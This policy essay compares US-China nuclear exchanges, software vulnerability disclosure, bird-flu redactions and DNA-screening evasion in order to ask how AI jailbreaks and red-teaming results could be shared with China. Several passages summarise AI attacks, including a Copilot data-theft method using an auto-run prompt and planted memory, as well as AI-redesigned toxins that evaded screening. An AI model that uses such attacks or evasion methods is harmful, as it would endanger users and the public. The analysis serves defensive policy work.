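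A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the damage for the Director of Central Intelligence, found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage. This had probably sped up China's work by showing it which approaches to concentrate on. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It could not tell how much of China's progress came from spying and how much from publications, leaks, declassified material, contact with foreign scientists or its own research.

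There is little evidence that the official exchanges were the source. The charges drew heavily on documents that an informant brought to the CIA in 1995. The programme held its first workshops in 1996 and began joint projects in 1997, too late to explain those documents, although earlier visits might have given something away. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) says that elaborate controls were in place from the start. Livermore was defending its own conduct, but Hecker, who had wanted a freer programme, complained at length about the same controls.

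The exchanges still ended after March 1999, when newspapers reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos and the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The Jeremiah panel had urged the government to assess what scientific contacts were worth before giving them up. Instead, American officials and members of Congress discouraged contact, and China cut its ties with the Energy Department's laboratories.

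The two sides tried to resume a few years later. The Chinese general in charge of weapons research asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. According to Hecker, the head of the American nuclear security agency could get his colleagues to agree that it had been legal but not that it had been beneficial, and the letter never came.

Less sensitive cooperation continued. American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. From 2014 to 2020, Stanford University worked with Chinese experts on subjects including protection against nuclear terrorism (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*). By July 2026, rivalry between the governments had derailed official work on nuclear security, but non-officials from both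 countries were still meeting at a training centre near Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier (NTI, 2026).

The programme failed even though its topics were carefully chosen, which is a warning for the AI dialogue. Washington had excluded weapons design, and six agencies supervised the scientists. But China was also obtaining secrets by other means, and nobody could show convincingly that the exchanges hadn't helped it do so. American officials now accuse Chinese companies of copying American AI models while preparing to discuss testing with the Chinese government. If Chinese developers produced a surprisingly good model soon after an exchange, critics could blame the exchange even if it had contributed nothing.

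The gap in knowledge also made the programme with China harder to defend. Los Alamos had a similar programme with Russian weapons scientists, whom Hecker regarded as peers. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, but China had carried out only about 45. Hecker accepted that China would have more to learn, so the United States would have to benefit through safer Chinese weapons and better knowledge of China's weapons programme. An American official sharing AI red-teaming methods would probably have to make the same argument.

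### How far does the comparison go?

The Americans who promoted nuclear locks to the Soviet Union were offering a safeguard. They were not offering anything like a method for setting off a locked weapon without the code, which would be the closest nuclear equivalent to a jailbreak. Their example supports telling a rival how to limit what an AI agent may do, or how to make sure a person approves its most dangerous actions, but it gives much less support to handing over working attacks.

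The Americans still had to explain what the locks were for. A warning that a rogue officer might try to fire a weapon describes a general type of threat, like the warning about essays disguised as fiction in the tutoring example. This history therefore also supports sharing general warnings about how AI safeguards fail.

The nuclear precedent gives weaker support for sharing safeguards that developers build into the model itself. A rule that an agent must ask before sending money is as easy to explain as an early lock on a nuclear weapon. Training a model to resist hidden instructions is more like designing a weapon for one-point safety, because the method may involve knowledge of how to build a better model. Knight and Singer's refusal to discuss safeguards that require access to a model's inner workings fits this distinction.

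AI attacks are in some ways more dangerous to share than methods for bypassing a nuclear lock. Someone who learns a jailbreak may need only an internet connection to use it, while someone who can bypass the lock still has to reach a weapon guarded by soldiers. But a developer can usually repair an online service faster than a government can replace a weak lock on every weapon.

The methods for measuring explosions and checking warheads let a state prove something about a secret object without revealing the secret. The secure computing environments for private AI tests have the same aim. But such methods are much better for checking a claim than for guiding a repair, because a chatbot's engineers could not learn from a failed check, or from a general warning, which request had got through.

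## How does software security share flaws with parties it does not trust?

Software companies regularly receive reports of flaws in their products from strangers, competitors and citizens of rival states. A good report contains everything an engineer needs to reproduce the failure, whereas the nuclear inspection methods keep the secret hidden. The people involved limit the danger mainly by controlling who gets the details and when.

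### From private report to public advisory

The usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker of a flawed product first and the public only after a fix or an agreed delay. Suppose a researcher finds that the tutoring company's website lets any pupil read other pupils' essays. She sends the company a private report with a proof of concept, which is working code or input that demonstrates the flaw. The company's engineers run it to confirm the problem, write a fix, and run it again to check that the fix works. They then publish an advisory, which lists the vulnerable versions and gives update instructions. The researcher may publish the proof of concept some weeks later or keep it private.

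A researcher who finds a flaw and the company that has to fix it don't have to trust each other much, because the researcher sets a deadline for publishing it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures* gives the typical period as 90 days. If the company ignores the report, the researcher may publish the flaw before the company has a fix. Researchers who wait usually get public credit and payment.

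Some finders release part of the information earlier. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, keeps a public list of its unfixed reports. Its *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists the maker, product, report date and deadline, but the technical details stay private until up to 30 days after a fix. The Zero Day Initiative, which acquires flaws from researchers, gives its parent company's customers filters that block attacks while the maker works on a patch. Zero Day Initiative's *Published Advisories* describes the flaws only afterwards.

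Either side can abandon the procedure. In spring 2026, someone using the name Nightmare Eclipse published proof-of-concept code for several flaws in Microsoft software before Microsoft had released patches. According to SC Media's *Microsoft denies legal action against researchers after slamming BlueHammer publisher*, three of the flaws soon entered the US government's catalogue of those that attackers have used. The attackers may have learned from the published code or found the flaws themselves. Nightmare Eclipse said they had tried the normal channel first and that Microsoft had deleted their account. Microsoft said it had not received the details before publication.

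Some security experts told Infosecurity Magazine that the 90-day deadline is now far too long, because AI tools find flaws so much faster. But people still have to review and accept the repairs. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how a Microsoft team used an AI system to search the core of the Linux operating system. The team reported 59 bugs and demonstrated eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a computer. By the time Microsoft published the results in November, Linux maintainers had merged 38 fixes. A shorter deadline might speed up the remaining fixes, or it might expose flaws before anyone had time to repair them.

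Even a fix can reveal the flaw, because anyone with the old and new versions of a program can compare them to find where the problem was. If the new version checks the length of a file name before opening the file, an attacker can guess that very long names cause trouble in the old one. One researcher told CyberScoop that defenders should expect attackers to turn patches into attacks quickly, and AI has already cut this work to hours in some cases. Once a patch is published, users therefore need to install it before attackers use it to exploit the flaw.

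### Marking how far a warning may travel

Organisations that exchange warnings often label them with the Traffic Light Protocol, a scheme maintained by FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to computer attacks. The sender chooses a label that sets how far the recipient is expected to share the information.

| Label | How far the recipient may pass the information |
|---|---|
| Red | To nobody beyond the individuals who received it |
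| Amber+Strict | To colleagues in the same organisation who need it |
| Amber | To those colleagues, and to the organisation's clients who need it |
| Green | To the wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | To anyone |

The most restrictive label can prevent a repair. If an American official gave a Chinese counterpart a working attack marked red, the counterpart could not pass it to the developer who had to repair the model. Amber+Strict would work better if the report went straight to the developer, because its engineers could use the report without sending it outside the company.

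The labels depend on the recipient's good faith. A sender can stop sharing with a recipient who ignores them, but by then the information has spread. The labels also don't override the laws of a recipient's country, and in China those laws may require the recipient to tell the government.

### Microsoft's early warnings to Chinese companies

The Microsoft Active Protections Program is the closest precedent for sharing attack details with a rival. Microsoft uses the program to give security companies technical guidance shortly before it releases its monthly patches. The companies use this guidance to build defences into their own products, so that customers who are slow to install a patch have some protection when attackers start studying it.

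In 2025, Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* put the number of Chinese members at about a dozen. They included Qi An Xin, one of the country's leading security companies. Mei Danowski, who writes about Chinese cybersecurity, said in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) that VenusTech and NSFOCUS, two of the oldest Chinese security companies, were reasonable choices for Microsoft if they were not on a sanctions list. Both have large businesses outside China. But other experts said Chinese security companies stand out for their willingness to take part in offensive hacking as well as defend clients.

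Microsoft had members of its MAPP programme sign non-disclosure agreements, and at least one broke its agreement. Microsoft announced in *MAPP Update* (2012) that it had removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies after investigating a leak of confidential data from the programme.

The July 2025 attacks on SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents, led to a much broader response. They compromised dozens of government agencies and companies. According to teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, which carries Reuters reporting, Microsoft had told programme members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. It first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July. The patch came out on 8 July, ProPublica reports, but attackers then used variants of the original flaws. Microsoft attributed early attacks to Chinese hackers, and Beijing denied involvement.

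Several experts suspected that a member had leaked the details, because the attacks began on the day of the last warning. The timing fits a leak but is weak evidence for one. Microsoft sent warnings 14 days, five days and one day before the patch, so any attack that began in those two weeks would have followed a warning. The attackers could also have found the flaws independently. Microsoft investigated a possible leak, but there is no public finding that a Chinese member was responsible. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, wrote in *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) that China has routinely used flaws in Microsoft products. Even if that is right, it doesn't show where these attackers got their information.

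Microsoft limited access in July without waiting for proof. The change applied to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", spokesman David Cuddy said, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those members would no longer receive proof-of-concept code, only "a more general written description" when the patch came out.

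That changed both what Microsoft shared and when. Even a very good description would now reach Chinese defenders only when the patch reached attackers, so the companies lost the head start the programme was meant to give them. The new restriction also depended on the law where a member worked, regardless of whether the member had done anything wrong. Microsoft could therefore apply it without proving a leak, but honest companies lost access too.

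It is hard to say whether defenders suffered, because no public figures show how much later the Chinese companies' customers now receive protection, or how many attacks succeed as a result. Some of those customers are outside China, so any harm may not be limited to Chinese organisations. The benefit is just as uncertain, because nobody has shown that fewer attacks now happen before a patch is released.

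A simple calculation shows when such a restriction would be worthwhile. If each of n recipients has an independent chance q of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 100 recipients each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent, and removing 12 of them lowers it only to 59 per cent. If those 12 each had a 10 per cent chance of leaking, removing them would lower the overall chance from 88 per cent to 59 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how cutting off a dozen members helps much more if they are unusually likely to leak. Microsoft's decision makes most sense if China's reporting law creates that extra risk.

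### China's two-day rule

The rule that concerned Microsoft took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, usually long before a patch exists. According to the machine translation of the rule in the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), the report must give the product and version and the flaw's technical characteristics, possible harm and reach. The list does not include proof-of-concept code.

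The rule also generally bars researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has a fix, which is similar to ordinary coordinated disclosure. In addition, they cannot give details of an undisclosed flaw to anyone overseas except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher could therefore report an undisclosed flaw in Windows to Microsoft but not to the American government.

The rule only encourages researchers who find flaws in other organisations' software to inform the authorities, but in practice reporting may be compulsory, as Cary and Del Rosso (2023) infer in *Sleight of hand*. A researcher at Alibaba reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program used all over the world, to its maintainers. Chinese regulators then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for failing to report the flaw to the ministry.

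Cary and Del Rosso also trace where the reports can go. The ministry shares them with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency centre. The centre runs a database whose partners include a contractor that has worked for the Chinese military and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. A report that a company makes to satisfy a safety rule can therefore reach people whose job is to break into computers.

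Intelligence officers could get the reports by this route, but that doesn't show that they use them for attacks. Cary and Del Rosso cite a 2017 analysis by the security company Recorded Future, which found that the intelligence service had probably delayed publishing serious flaws so that its hackers could use them. However, that analysis predates the rule and concerns a different database. The intelligence service also gets flaws through a partnership scheme it runs with 151 companies, whose membership requirements imply that they supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical.

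The number of attacks is weak evidence of misuse, because analysts have treated both a rise and a fall as possible signs of it. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and that the new rule was a likely cause. Later, Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* counted 12 zero-days used by China in 2023 and only five in 2024, and described the fall as a possible sign that China was saving them for a crisis. Recorded Future, which sells protection against such attacks, acknowledges that investigators may have missed some.

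There is also little evidence that the rule immediately stopped Chinese researchers from helping foreign companies. The Atlantic Council's researchers found no significant effect in most of the software they studied. Reports to Microsoft from the Chinese company Qihoo 360 collapsed in 2020, but American trade restrictions on the company explain the timing better than the Chinese rule does. Data on industrial control systems are more worrying. A Chinese public database listed a few hundred flaws in such systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting its own flaws to the ministry but wasn't receiving the reports other people made about its products.

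The system probably helps Chinese defenders as well. If security companies can see the reports, they can prepare to detect an attack before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso, who are generally very critical of the rule, say this access would give China a significant defensive advantage over the American system, but they couldn't confirm that companies had it.

In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, Katie Moussouris, who helped develop the practice of paying researchers to report flaws, warned that other hackers could steal the unpatched flaws a government collects. She said the danger would grow if more countries copied China's rule.

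The rule's effect on AI depends largely on whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw. The rule covers "network products" (hardware and software), and the ministries wrote it before chatbots became widespread. If it applies, a Chinese developer that received a working attack from Washington would have two days to pass on its technical characteristics, however the sender had labelled it. An attack that also worked on American models could then reach Chinese intelligence simply because the developer obeyed the law. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, indicates that the reporting duty still applies. Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* points out that companies working in both countries can also face conflicting American export rules.

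### What Washington keeps

The United States holds back flaws too. Its Vulnerabilities Equities Process governs what happens when a government agency finds or buys a flaw that the maker doesn't know about. Under a charter published in 2017, the agency submits the flaw to a board that includes both security and intelligence agencies. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, whether others are likely to find the flaw, and how valuable it would be for intelligence or law enforcement. It then decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret, and periodically reviews the flaws it keeps secret.

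Recorded Future says the process generally favours disclosure. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because they can read the criteria but not the decisions. The charter also allows exceptions, such as when an agreement with a foreign partner restricts what an agency may disclose.

EternalBlue, the National Security Agency's attack on Windows, leaked in 2017, and others used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which damaged computers around the world. When China announced its reporting rule, a commentator for Information Security Buzz recalled the case and noted that other countries' security agencies also hoard attacks. Moussouris's warning about stolen flaws therefore applies to the United States as well as China.

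The two systems still differ in who must report flaws. The American process covers flaws that the government itself holds, and Cary and Del Rosso note that the US government has no general means of making companies or researchers report what they find. So a Chinese agency that privately warned an American developer would not automatically be informing American intelligence, though the developer might choose to pass the warning on. An American agency that warned a Chinese developer would have more reason to assume that the Chinese state would see the warning. Chinese officials, however, could reasonably ask whether the United States was sharing its best attacks or only those its intelligence agencies no longer needed.

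### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not publicly release Claude Mythos, a tool that could find software flaws in large numbers. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access for defensive work. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* lists the initial partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software.

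By July, the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. None was Chinese. A Chinese think tank had asked for access to Mythos, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. American export restrictions later left the company with much less choice. In mid-July, the US government was still limiting the newer Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander think giving China access for defence might be useful but is politically impossible, and that it should not be on the agenda for the talks.

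Chinese users can still benefit from some of the project's work. If a partner finds a flaw in Linux, the fix goes into public code that Chinese companies also use. But Chinese defenders learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers, much like the Chinese members of Microsoft's programme after July 2025. Software used mainly in China gets less help, since the partners have little reason to examine it.

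This arrangement withholds the method and shares the results, nearly the reverse of Knight and Singer's rule. It can work for software because the shared result is a repair. A partner can release a patch without giving anyone Mythos or explaining how to use it to search for flaws.

### When there is no patch to send

Some AI faults fit ordinary software disclosure quite well. In August 2026, the security company Varonis described a way to steal data through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attack combined an automatically run prompt, access to connected services, and false information planted in the assistant's memory. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, Varonis found no sign that anyone had used the attack, and on the day Varonis published the details, Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers, so users didn't need to install anything.

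That attack depended heavily on the software around the model, which Microsoft could change directly. A model that can be prompted to give dangerous advice is harder to repair, because the behaviour comes from billions of parameters and an engineer can't fix it by correcting a line of code. A developer might declare the fault fixed after 90 days, but the published attack might work again on the next model or with a few words changed.

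Reporting AI faults also takes more detail. According to *Policy Pulse*, an engineer trying to reproduce a fault like Copilot's may need the prompts, the assistant's permissions, the state of the model and any changes to its memory. Ordinary report forms rarely cover these. A general written description therefore replaces a working example less well in AI than in Microsoft's programme, where the Chinese members received the description together with a finished patch.

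Developers cannot recall open-weight models, so it is hard to choose a safe date for publishing an attack on one. Old copies of ordinary software also go unpatched for years, and Recorded Future says Chinese hackers exploit them effectively. But most owners of those copies would be safer with the patch, and many eventually install it. Someone who keeps an old open-weight model because it is easy to misuse has no reason to replace it.

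## What happened when biologists tried to withhold methods?

In December 2011, an American advisory board asked two scientific journals to remove the methods from papers on bird flu. It withdrew the request less than four months later, and the journals published both papers in full. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft published a paper about a flaw in DNA screening but withheld its most sensitive data. The biggest difference between the two cases was that the Microsoft team had found a way to give the withheld material to people who needed it.

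### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011, two teams altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Until then, scientists hadn't known whether the virus could spread between mammals this way. The results were therefore a warning that a pandemic was possible, but the papers also described the genetic changes involved.

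Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that people could misuse, reviewed both. It recommended that the journals publish the general findings but withhold key details, because someone could use them to create and release a dangerous virus, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. The board could only advise, and the editors of *Science* said their decision would depend heavily on whether the government produced a clear plan for giving the withheld details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

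In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the papers. They favoured publishing both in full after a delay, so that officials could first explain the work to the public and review the safety of the laboratories. The group included Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers, so it was not neutral. But it heard unpublished data that the American board had not seen in its first review.

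The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the majority thought nobody could use the revised papers to cause harm in the near future, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. New evidence about how the virus was changing in nature also suggested that knowing the specific mutations could help health officials recognise a threatening strain and choose which vaccines to stockpile.

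The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone who wanted to cause harm. They also doubted its benefits, because natural viruses might evolve differently from the laboratory ones, and looking for these particular mutations could distract officials from more important ones. In any case, they thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

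The reversal was therefore partly a response to new information. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports that Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the airborne virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said he thought the board now better understood what the work meant for public health. But board member Michael Osterholm complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, that the meeting had been more about finding a way out of a difficult situation than about weighing risks and benefits.

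The board still said Fouchier should not add any information that would let someone build a highly dangerous virus that spreads through the air.

### Why the redaction failed

Health officials and scientists in countries where H5N1 was circulating had the best claim to the missing details. Most were outside the United States, and nobody had a lawful and practical way to share the details only with them. American export controls generally exempt publicly available research, but a restricted version for selected foreigners might have needed licences. In March, the board was still asking for "an effective and feasible mechanism" for controlled access, and said many of the obstacles were legal.

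Without such a mechanism, a health official in Vietnam or Indonesia would have learned from the redacted papers that the virus could become much more dangerous, but not which changes to look for. The board worried that other countries would think the United States was keeping useful health information to itself and become less willing to cooperate. That would have hurt flu research, because researchers depend on affected countries to send them samples of new strains.

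The redaction also came late. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and colleagues, reviewers and editors had read the papers. The board noted that both teams had used "well-known techniques", so removing the methods would mainly have stopped people with less skill. The board concluded that officials should look for such problems early in a project, when they can still change the research.

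The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his revised paper to Science in the United States, even though an American board had approved it, because doing so would be an export of sensitive technology. Fouchier objected that this was censorship of basic research and at first said he would publish without a licence. He later applied for one, and the government granted it in late April. His employer challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside two years later but did not settle whether scientists need a licence to publish such work.

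The US health secretary had accepted the board's advice on 20 April. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

In this case, nobody withheld the biological methods for long enough to find out whether withholding them can work. No one is known to have used the papers to cause harm, but few people have the skill and equipment to do so, and an attempt might stay secret. The case gives much better evidence about procedure. A government that asks scientists to remove details before deciding who may have them will probably face strong pressure to put them back.

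### A flaw in DNA screening

Biologists who want to study a protein often order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist manufacturer. Screening software checks these orders for sequences from dangerous toxins and germs, mostly by comparing them to known ones. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft asked whether artificial intelligence could redesign a toxin so that the software wouldn't recognize its sequence but the protein might still work. They called this paraphrasing.

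The researchers began with ricin, a well-known poison, and redesigned it using AI tools that anyone can download. Two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to run the redesigned sequences through their screening. Up to 100 per cent got past it, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The researchers then tested about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins. The results varied widely between screening tools, and one tool missed more than three-quarters of the potential toxins.

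The team treated the problem like an unknown software flaw. It told a few trusted people, including White House officials, and worked with the makers of the screening tools on a fix. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team saw little point in keeping the problem from anyone else who already had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours.

Around July 2024, the team gave the warning and the fix to members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries. BGI, a large Chinese genomics company, has been a member, so the fix may have reached China this way. The public learned of the problem from a preprint that December and a fuller paper in Science in October 2025.

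After the fix, the tools caught 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work, according to Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. That figure is an average across tools, so some manufacturers may do worse. The researchers used computer predictions to judge which designs were likely to work. They made none of the proteins, and it is unclear whether the redesigned versions would still be harmful, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The study is strong evidence that the screening tools had a blind spot and that the fix made it much smaller, but weaker evidence of how much danger the blind spot had posed. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins.

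### Sharing the withheld data

The companies fixed the original ricin problem within a week or two. Deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and two years, Wittmann said on Microsoft's research podcast. Some of the government officials and biosecurity experts who advised the team wanted full disclosure so that others could build better defences, while some thought it was too dangerous to share anything.

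The team first sent Science a version with little detail. The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that the journal rejected it because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the team had left out. The flu papers had caused much the same conflict, but this time the researchers proposed a way to share the details selectively.

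They gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and one of the paper's contributors, said they had sorted the material by asking what each file would add for someone who could already download the design tools. Some details turned out to add so little that the team put them back into the public paper. The rest went into three tiers:

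| Withheld material | Why it could help someone do harm |
|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | They would save the work of generating them |
| The sequences with the screening results | They would also show which designs had escaped detection |
| The complete software | It would make the whole process easier to repeat |

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the system. A researcher who wants the material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they intend to use it. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the data. IBBIS can release material more widely when the risk falls, and the team has paid for an endowment to keep the service running.

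The committee is supposed to grant most reasonable requests. Alexanian said that applicants without a recognised employer can explain why they don't have one, and that rejected applicants are given the reasons and can challenge them. She was enthusiastic about the scheme, but she helped design it, and it is still new.

Withholding was easier here than with bird flu because only a fairly small group of screening companies needed to act on the warning, and they could protect everyone else without revealing the dangerous designs. With bird flu, health laboratories all over the world had a use for the mutations, and no company could send out a fix.

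Some AI attacks resemble the screening flaw. If an attack hijacks an agent running on a developer's own servers, the developer is the main party that needs the working example. An attack on an open-weight model is closer to the flu case because many companies may run their own copies, although most of them need only a repaired version.

Screening companies will also need more than one fix. Diggans wanted researchers to repeat the exercise every six months, because the design tools in the study were already two years old when the paper appeared. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi write in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that flaws tend to affect several screening tools at once. They describe a consortium that now coordinates the response, so anyone who finds a flaw doesn't have to work out whom to tell.

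### Checking orders against a list nobody can read

Screening software needs a list of dangerous sequences, but a detailed list could help someone choose a weapon. Most of these sequences are already in public databases, but the problem would be worse if scientists discovered a new hazard and wanted manufacturers to block it without announcing what it was.

SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit, has built a free system that screens DNA orders without giving manufacturers the list of hazardous sequences. Its software cuts each order into short fragments and converts each fragment into a number. The operators have converted the hazardous fragments in the same way and scrambled the resulting numbers with a secret key, so the stored list contains only scrambled entries.

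The manufacturer can't scramble its own fragments without the key, and it doesn't want to show a customer's order to whoever holds the key. The two sides therefore work together. If x is the number for a fragment, r is a random number chosen by the manufacturer's software and k is the secret key, the steps are:

1. The manufacturer's software hides x by calculating xʳ, and sends the result to the key holders.
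2. The key holders raise it to the power k and send back xʳᵏ.
3. The manufacturer's software removes r, which leaves xᵏ.
4. The system checks whether xᵏ is on the scrambled list.

Everyone does these calculations with remainders, which makes them very hard to reverse when the numbers are large. An example with small numbers shows that the method works. Suppose x is 4, r is 3 and k is 5, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The manufacturer calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. The key holders raise 18 to the fifth power, which leaves 3. The manufacturer then cancels its random number by raising that 3 to the fourth power, because with these remainders, cubing a number and then raising it to the fourth power brings back the original. This gives 81, which leaves 12. If the same fragment is on the list, its scrambled entry is 4⁵ = 1,024, which also leaves 12, so the system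 flags the order.

The key holders never see x, and the manufacturer never sees k or the original list. SecureDNA also splits the key between several servers, so someone who breaks into one of them can't unscramble the list. This lets more manufacturers use the defence without letting more people read the list.

The secrecy is imperfect because when the system flags an order, the manufacturer learns that something in it is on the list. A dishonest user could discover more entries by submitting many guesses, so the operators have to know who their users are and limit suspicious searches. Because the system looks for exact matches, the operators also have to predict altered versions of a hazard and add them in advance.

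That last limitation would matter even more for AI. Two developers could use the same mathematics to check users' prompts against a hidden list of known jailbreaks, but the check would miss a jailbreak that had been slightly reworded, because the new wording would produce a different number.

### Could a rival's experts qualify?

The bird flu dispute and the screening project both suggest that two states should agree on who may receive sensitive details before either withholds them. Such an agreement would be harder to reach between the United States and China than among the scientists who apply to IBBIS. Microsoft doesn't mention nationality in its description of the scheme, so a Chinese university researcher with a relevant project could presumably apply. The committee would then have to decide how much weight to give the applicant's links with the Chinese state.

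American policy on biology has been moving towards excluding Chinese institutions. In April 2025, NIH barred institutions in China and several other countries from its controlled-access databases, which hold sensitive information such as human genetic data. On 5 May, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, including China. Gain-of-function research of this kind makes a germ more harmful or transmissible, as the ferret experiments did.

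The same order suspended federal funding for such work in the United States until the government had a new policy. It gave officials 120 days to write one, and they missed the deadline. The order also required them to revise the 2024 rules under which federally funded researchers must buy DNA from companies that screen orders. Diggans said that October that the revision was still under way. NIH has since proposed a broader biosafety policy to replace its guidelines on genetically engineered material, according to its *Request for Comment*. The proposal mainly concerns laboratory safety, such as training and containment, and would not create a way to share sensitive methods with a rival.

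Personal vetting can approve a scientist whom a ban on a whole country would exclude. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, one of the world's leading cryptographers, helped design SecureDNA's system with colleagues in Shanghai and at MIT. A committee that judged him by his work would have good reason to trust him with a problem in DNA screening. The NIH rule would deny him access to the agency's controlled data solely because his university is in China.

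SecureDNA's designers could work together on the method without all of them seeing the hazard list, but engineers repairing a Chinese AI model would often need the attack itself. They might sincerely promise to keep it within their company, but Chinese law could require the company to report it to the government. A committee like the one at IBBIS can check an engineer's identity and reasons for asking, but it can't exempt the engineer's employer from that law.

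## What do secrecy and export laws already decide?

American law also restricts what officials and companies can tell a Chinese counterpart. Officials can't freely reveal classified information, and a company may need an export licence before it explains certain technology to a foreigner, even if the conversation takes place in Washington. The law is clear about nuclear weapons but much less clear about jailbreaks, because most of its drafters were thinking of weapons, machines and ordinary software.

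### What the US government can classify

Most American secrecy rules come from the president, not Congress. President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set out a single system for classifying information. Agency heads and other authorised officials can classify information if they could reasonably expect its release to damage national security. The information must belong to the government, come from it or be under its control. It must also concern one of several listed subjects, including technology related to national security and the vulnerabilities of systems important to national security.

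When a company working alone finds a jailbreak in its own model, the government normally can't classify the finding. If a government tester finds the same jailbreak, an official may be able to classify it. Companies and agencies now do more of this work together. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to give them expanded early access to its models and safeguards. The government probably can't classify a company's own finding just because the company sent it a copy. But if an agency classified what its own testers found, company engineers without security clearances couldn't see a description of a fault in their own model.

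The order bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. That would protect a study of why language models obey instructions hidden in a web page, but not a test of whether a model can help someone attack a power station.

Negotiators can often ask colleagues in their own government to lift classification restrictions. The agency that classified a result can declassify it, and the government can authorise officials to share secrets with another state. A US president can also rewrite the executive order on classification without Congress.

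### Nuclear weapon information

Nuclear information is harder to release because Congress protected it by statute. In 1946 Congress created a category called Restricted Data, which it kept in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The category includes information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment someone creates it, without an official's decision, and stays classified until the government declassifies it.

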